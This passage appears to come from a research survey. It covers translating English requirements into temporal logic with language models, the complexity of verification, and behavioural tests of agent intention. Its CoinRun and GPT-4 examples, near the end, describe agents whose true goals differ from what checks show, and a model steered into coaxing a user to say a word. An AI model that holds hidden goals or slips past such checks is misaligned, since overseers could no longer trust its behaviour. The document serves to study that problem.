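Suppose someone asks the robot to deliver the sample without ever making noise. The correct formula is F d ∧ G ¬n. A language model might write F d ∧ F ¬n, which requires only that the robot be quiet at some moment. This formula is grammatical, and the lift plan satisfies it because the robot is quiet before it sets off. The model checker would approve a noisy delivery even though it worked correctly. Dantas and colleagues call this false assurance and consider translation the weakest point of the process.

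The survey's main evidence comes from a benchmark in which models translate descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a standard planning language. GPT-4o's output was grammatical 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning 24.8% of the time. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%. The system in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), which translates into linear temporal logic, has a similar gap: 93.7% of its output was grammatical and 27.8% was correct.

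Three other tests cover newer models or richer logics. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, generated 897 temporal formulas at random and added 578 rewritten versions with the same meanings. They had a program and three language models express each formula in English, then asked models to recover the formulas. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tests six models on requirements written in free text. Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, had two experts write 1,100 examples for ATL and ATL*.

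| Source | Model | Correct translations |
|---|---|---|
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five examples | 15.4% |
| Bayat and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a few examples | 46.7% |
| Bayat and colleagues | GPT-5.5, a few examples | 66.8% |
| Bayat and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7, a few examples | 69.0% |
| *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements* | GPT 5.2, one attempt | 83% |
| Aruta and colleagues | Small fine-tuned model | 84% |
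| Aruta and colleagues | Strongest proprietary model | 86% |

The tests differ too much to rank the rows against each other. Bayat and colleagues include formulas far more complicated than most instructions to a robot, and success fell as the formulas grew. They compare meanings with a program that decides whether two formulas are true of exactly the same runs, while Aruta and colleagues use a language model as judge. Newer models are now available, so current success rates are probably higher.

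Some of the errors come from the English sentences. Bayat and colleagues reviewed the sentences that every model got wrong and rewrote 29.3% of the paraphrases, which raised the average success rate by about ten percentage points. Aruta and colleagues include deliberately ambiguous sentences in their dataset, such as "Every agent can prevent a breach". This may mean that each agent can prevent at least one breach, not necessarily the same one, or that there is one breach which every agent can prevent. The dataset accepts both readings, but a hospital that wants a particular one has to specify it.

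Asking a model for several translations of a requirement helps only if someone can pick the right one. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements*, at least one of GPT 5.2's five attempts was right for 93% of the requirements, but it was also the least consistent of the six models. Some of its formulas looked different but had the same meaning, so a program that compares meanings could group them and leave the user fewer to choose from.

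Bayat and colleagues translate the formula back into English by fixed rules and ask the user to approve the result. This would catch the mistake about noise, since the user would read "eventually not noise" where they expected "always". The check is less reliable for "the robot makes no noise until it has delivered the sample". The formula ¬n U d requires the robot to deliver the sample eventually, but a user may approve the sentence without noticing this, because in ordinary English it can also be true of a robot that stays quiet and never delivers anything.

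Translating the plan is easier to avoid than translating the goal. *CaMeLoT* (2026) has the language model write its plan in a restricted form of Python. A program turns this code into a finite-state model and checks it before the agent uses any tool, and the planner can use a counterexample to repair the plan. The policy that the plan is checked against may still start out as an English sentence. *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) adds a test for contradictions between a language model's plan and the formal specification, before another program computes the detailed control of the machines. This test can reveal that one of the two is wrong, but it cannot detect a misunderstanding that both contain.

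Even with a correct formula, a check guarantees something only about the model of the world it uses, as *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) points out in a review of methods for robots. If the ward's ramp is steeper than in the model and takes 3 units, a plan that passed every check may leave the robot stranded.

### How much computation does a check need?

Checking one fixed plan whose actions have fixed results takes little computation, because a program only has to follow the steps. It is much harder to check everything a system might do. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) cites Sistla and Clarke's 1985 result that reasoning in linear temporal logic is PSPACE-complete in the worst case. An algorithm can solve such a problem with a polynomial amount of memory, but all known algorithms take exponential time on the hardest cases.

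The amount of computation also depends on how one describes the system. Five yes-or-no variables are enough for the robot, one each for d, s and n and two for the battery level, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Adding 40 yes-or-no facts about doors and patients makes the description nine times as long but raises the number of combinations to 2⁴⁵, about 35 trillion. An algorithm that is fast relative to the number of states may therefore be impractically slow relative to the length of the description.

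*The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) compares the two measures. Its own results concern agents that see only part of the state and follow strategies without memory. The first row of the table gives earlier results for agents that see the whole state.

| What the checker has to decide | States listed one by one | Compact description |
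|---|---|---|
| ATL, full information | Polynomial time | EXP-complete |
| ATL, limited information | Δ₂ᴾ | Pᴺᴱˣᴾ-complete |
| ATL*, limited information | PSPACE | Pᴺᴱˣᴾ-complete |
| Strategy Logic with knowledge | PSPACE | AEXP(poly)-complete |

EXP-complete problems take exponential time. The second row reflects the difficulty of finding a strategy for an agent with limited information. Such a strategy assigns one action to each thing the agent might observe. If all the states are listed, the strategy is no longer than the list, so an algorithm could guess it and quickly check whether it works. Problems that can be solved this way form the class NP. A formula about several abilities may require several such guesses, which puts the problem in Δ₂ᴾ, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time given answers to NP questions.

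With a compact description, the table may be exponentially long. Each guess then belongs to the larger class NEXP, and Pᴺᴱˣᴾ allows a polynomial number of guesses. Huang, Chen and Su had classified ATL with limited information as NEXP-complete, which amounts to a single guess. He and colleagues correct this classification. AEXP(poly) allows exponential time and a polynomial number of alternations between "there is" and "for every", which suits a logic whose formulas can contain long chains of both.

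The difficulty of the check also depends on whether the agents must know that their strategy works. For a compactly described system, deciding whether a group can ensure an outcome in one step is in PSPACE if they need not know this, and Pᴺᴱˣᴾ-complete if they must.

These results are worst cases, and many practical systems are easier to check. But because of the worst cases, a hospital should not expect one program to check every strategy for every robot in the building. It may have to check only single plans or small parts of the system.

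### Estimating an intention from behaviour

A program written in a BDI language stores its goals where an engineer can read them, but a neural network trained by trial and error does not, so an engineer has to infer its goals from what it does. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) compares how well an agent brings about a given outcome with the best and the worst that any agent could do.

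They describe the surroundings as a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. A policy π determines which action the agent takes in each state. For an outcome such as a collision, a probabilistic model checker computes three numbers at a state s: the probability of the outcome under the agent's own policy, P_π(s), and the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy under consideration could produce, P_max(s) and P_min(s). Two measures follow:

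scope of agency: σ(s) = P_max(s) − P_min(s)

intention quotient: ρ(s) = (P_π(s) − P_min(s)) / (P_max(s) − P_min(s))

Suppose the best policy for causing a collision succeeds 80% of the time, the worst 20%, and the agent's own 65%. The scope of agency is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the intention quotient is (0.65 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.75. For a whole sequence of states, Cano Córdoba and colleagues average the scope of agency and the intention quotient separately, giving more weight in the second average to states where the agent had more influence. They treat high values of both averages as evidence of intention, and a low average quotient as evidence against it if the agent had enough influence.

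Their experiment simulates a car that hits a pedestrian on a crosswalk, on a slippery road where a parked truck blocks the view. The model has about 120,000 states, and the car can brake, accelerate or coast. To keep the comparison realistic, they exclude policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. They count a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it, provided that the scope of agency is at least 0.5.

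(As printed, their definition counts a collision whenever the car and the pedestrian are within 5 metres of each other along the street *or* across it. That must be a slip for "and", since otherwise the car could hit someone at the far end of the street.)

The quotient for the original accident was 0.73, but the scope of agency was only 0.18 because the car could do little on the ice. The method therefore generated similar accidents with a different road surface, a more or less careful pedestrian, or no truck, and stopped when it reached a verdict or had examined 100 cases. The table shows the result for three driving policies.

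| Policy | Accidents examined | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
| Second | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | None |
| Third | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intention |

The variations are the most convincing part of the method. The three policies were hard to tell apart on the icy road, but even one variation in which the car had more control could separate them. The word "intention" is less convincing, because a high quotient does not distinguish malice from recklessness. A car that never brakes because it aims to save time may be nearly as likely to hit someone as a car that aims to hit them.

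More generally, the method cannot be used to identify a single goal when the behaviour fits several outcomes perfectly. Suppose the hospital robot takes the lift and then scans. At the start, the best policy for making noise and the robot's own policy are both certain to make it, and the worst policy is certain to avoid it. The quotient and the scope of agency are therefore both 1, the highest possible value. They are also 1 for delivering the sample, for doing both jobs and for emptying the battery, so all four outcomes fit equally well. Shah's argument that any behaviour maximises some utility function is the extreme case of this problem.

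Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a correct model of everything relevant and a description of the agent as a policy in that model, which may be hard to extract from a neural network. The method also does not account for what the agent believes. A car that never detects the pedestrian because its sensor is broken might score as high as one that aims for the pedestrian, although only the second could intend the collision. Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore claim to provide only incomplete evidence of intention. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) proposes using the two measures after an autonomous system has caused harm, to help determine who is responsible.

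### What if the outcome were guaranteed?

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention by the agent's reasons for choosing its action. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so their growth is a reason she waters them. In general, an agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing that outcome under some alternative action would make the alternative just as good.

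To make this precise, they use a causal model, which is a graph with a decision, other variables that depend on it or on chance, and the agent's utility. Let π be the agent's policy, π′ an alternative, and Y a set of variables. The agent intends the outcomes in Y if, for some alternative π′,

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y held at the values it has under π]

and no smaller set than Y makes this true. E[U] is the expected utility according to the agent's own beliefs. The full definition also lets one hold Y fixed only in some circumstances. A spy who signals to submarines may intend them to sail into a minefield when they receive the signal, but not when they miss it and go there by chance.

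Requiring Y to be as small as possible excludes side effects. In one of their examples, Alice gives to charity to help, to look generous and to pay less tax, and any one of these benefits alone would not be enough. She also gets the charity's newsletter. Suppose that any two of the benefits would be enough. If one were already guaranteed, she would still give to get the other two. If two were guaranteed, she would not give, because giving would add only the third. Each pair of benefits is therefore a smallest set that would stop her from giving if it were guaranteed. She intends all three benefits because each belongs to such a pair, but she doesn't intend to get the newsletter, which belongs to none.

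Let the robot's utility be 1 for each job it completes. Its policy is to take the lift and then scan, which gives a total utility of 2.

| Guaranteed outcome | Alternative | Utility without the guarantee | Utility with it | Intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample delivered | Scan, then wait | 1 | 2 | yes |
| Floor scanned | Lift, then wait | 1 | 2 | yes |
| Lift ridden | Scan, then wait | 1 | 2 | yes |
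| Noise made | Any worse plan | 0 or 1 | unchanged | no |

The robot therefore intends to ride the lift but does not intend the noise, even though the two are true at exactly the same moments. Most logics of intention could not separate them, and the hyperintensional one did so only because the modeller left noise out of the robot's problem. Here the difference is causal, because riding the lift delivers the sample and making noise does not. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the graph contains a path from its decision through that outcome to its utility. The definition counts means as intended and side effects as unintended, as people usually expect. It is the best treatment of the side-effect problem so far, provided one knows the agent's utility and its beliefs about causes.

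For a trained network one usually knows neither, so Ward and colleagues add a test of behaviour. An observer guarantees an outcome and looks at whether the agent changes its policy. If a nurse delivers the sample and the robot then skips the lift, delivery was probably a reason for taking it. They prove that the test agrees with the definition under two conditions:

- The agent chooses an optimal policy after every change to its surroundings.
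- It keeps its original policy only if that policy is strictly better than the alternative.

The second condition is easy to overlook. If a robot's objective ignores battery use, the robot loses nothing by riding the lift after the nurse has delivered the sample. If it rides anyway, out of habit, the test fails to detect an intention the robot had.

Ward and colleagues tried the test on GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the test, GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical help. In another conversation, GPT-4 was instructed to get the user to say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said "banana", but continued if the user said "apple".

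The test worked less well in a third case, in which GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English. When the user added that they already knew how to make it, and named the explosive, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped once the user already had the knowledge. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised the instructions at first, or that the added sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm. The test guarantees an outcome to a language model by adding text to the prompt, and that text may also affect the response in other ways. These cases are also single demonstrations on one model, so they illustrate the method but don't measure how often it works.

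The test is more reliable in a video game, where researchers can change the game world directly. In CoinRun, an agent has to reach a coin while avoiding obstacles. Researchers trained one agent only on levels with the coin at the far right, and another on levels with the coin in various places. Ward and colleagues apply their test to earlier experiments in which researchers put the coin right in front of the agent. The first agent still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not by itself its reason for going there. The second no longer headed for the end, which is evidence that it had been going there to get the coin.

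In the ordinary levels, both agents run to the right and end up with the coin. A plan checker with the goal "eventually collect the coin" would pass both every time, although only one was trying to collect it. The check would be correct about what happens in those levels, but it would not show that an agent holds the stated goal, which matters because the two agents can behave differently once someone moves the coin.
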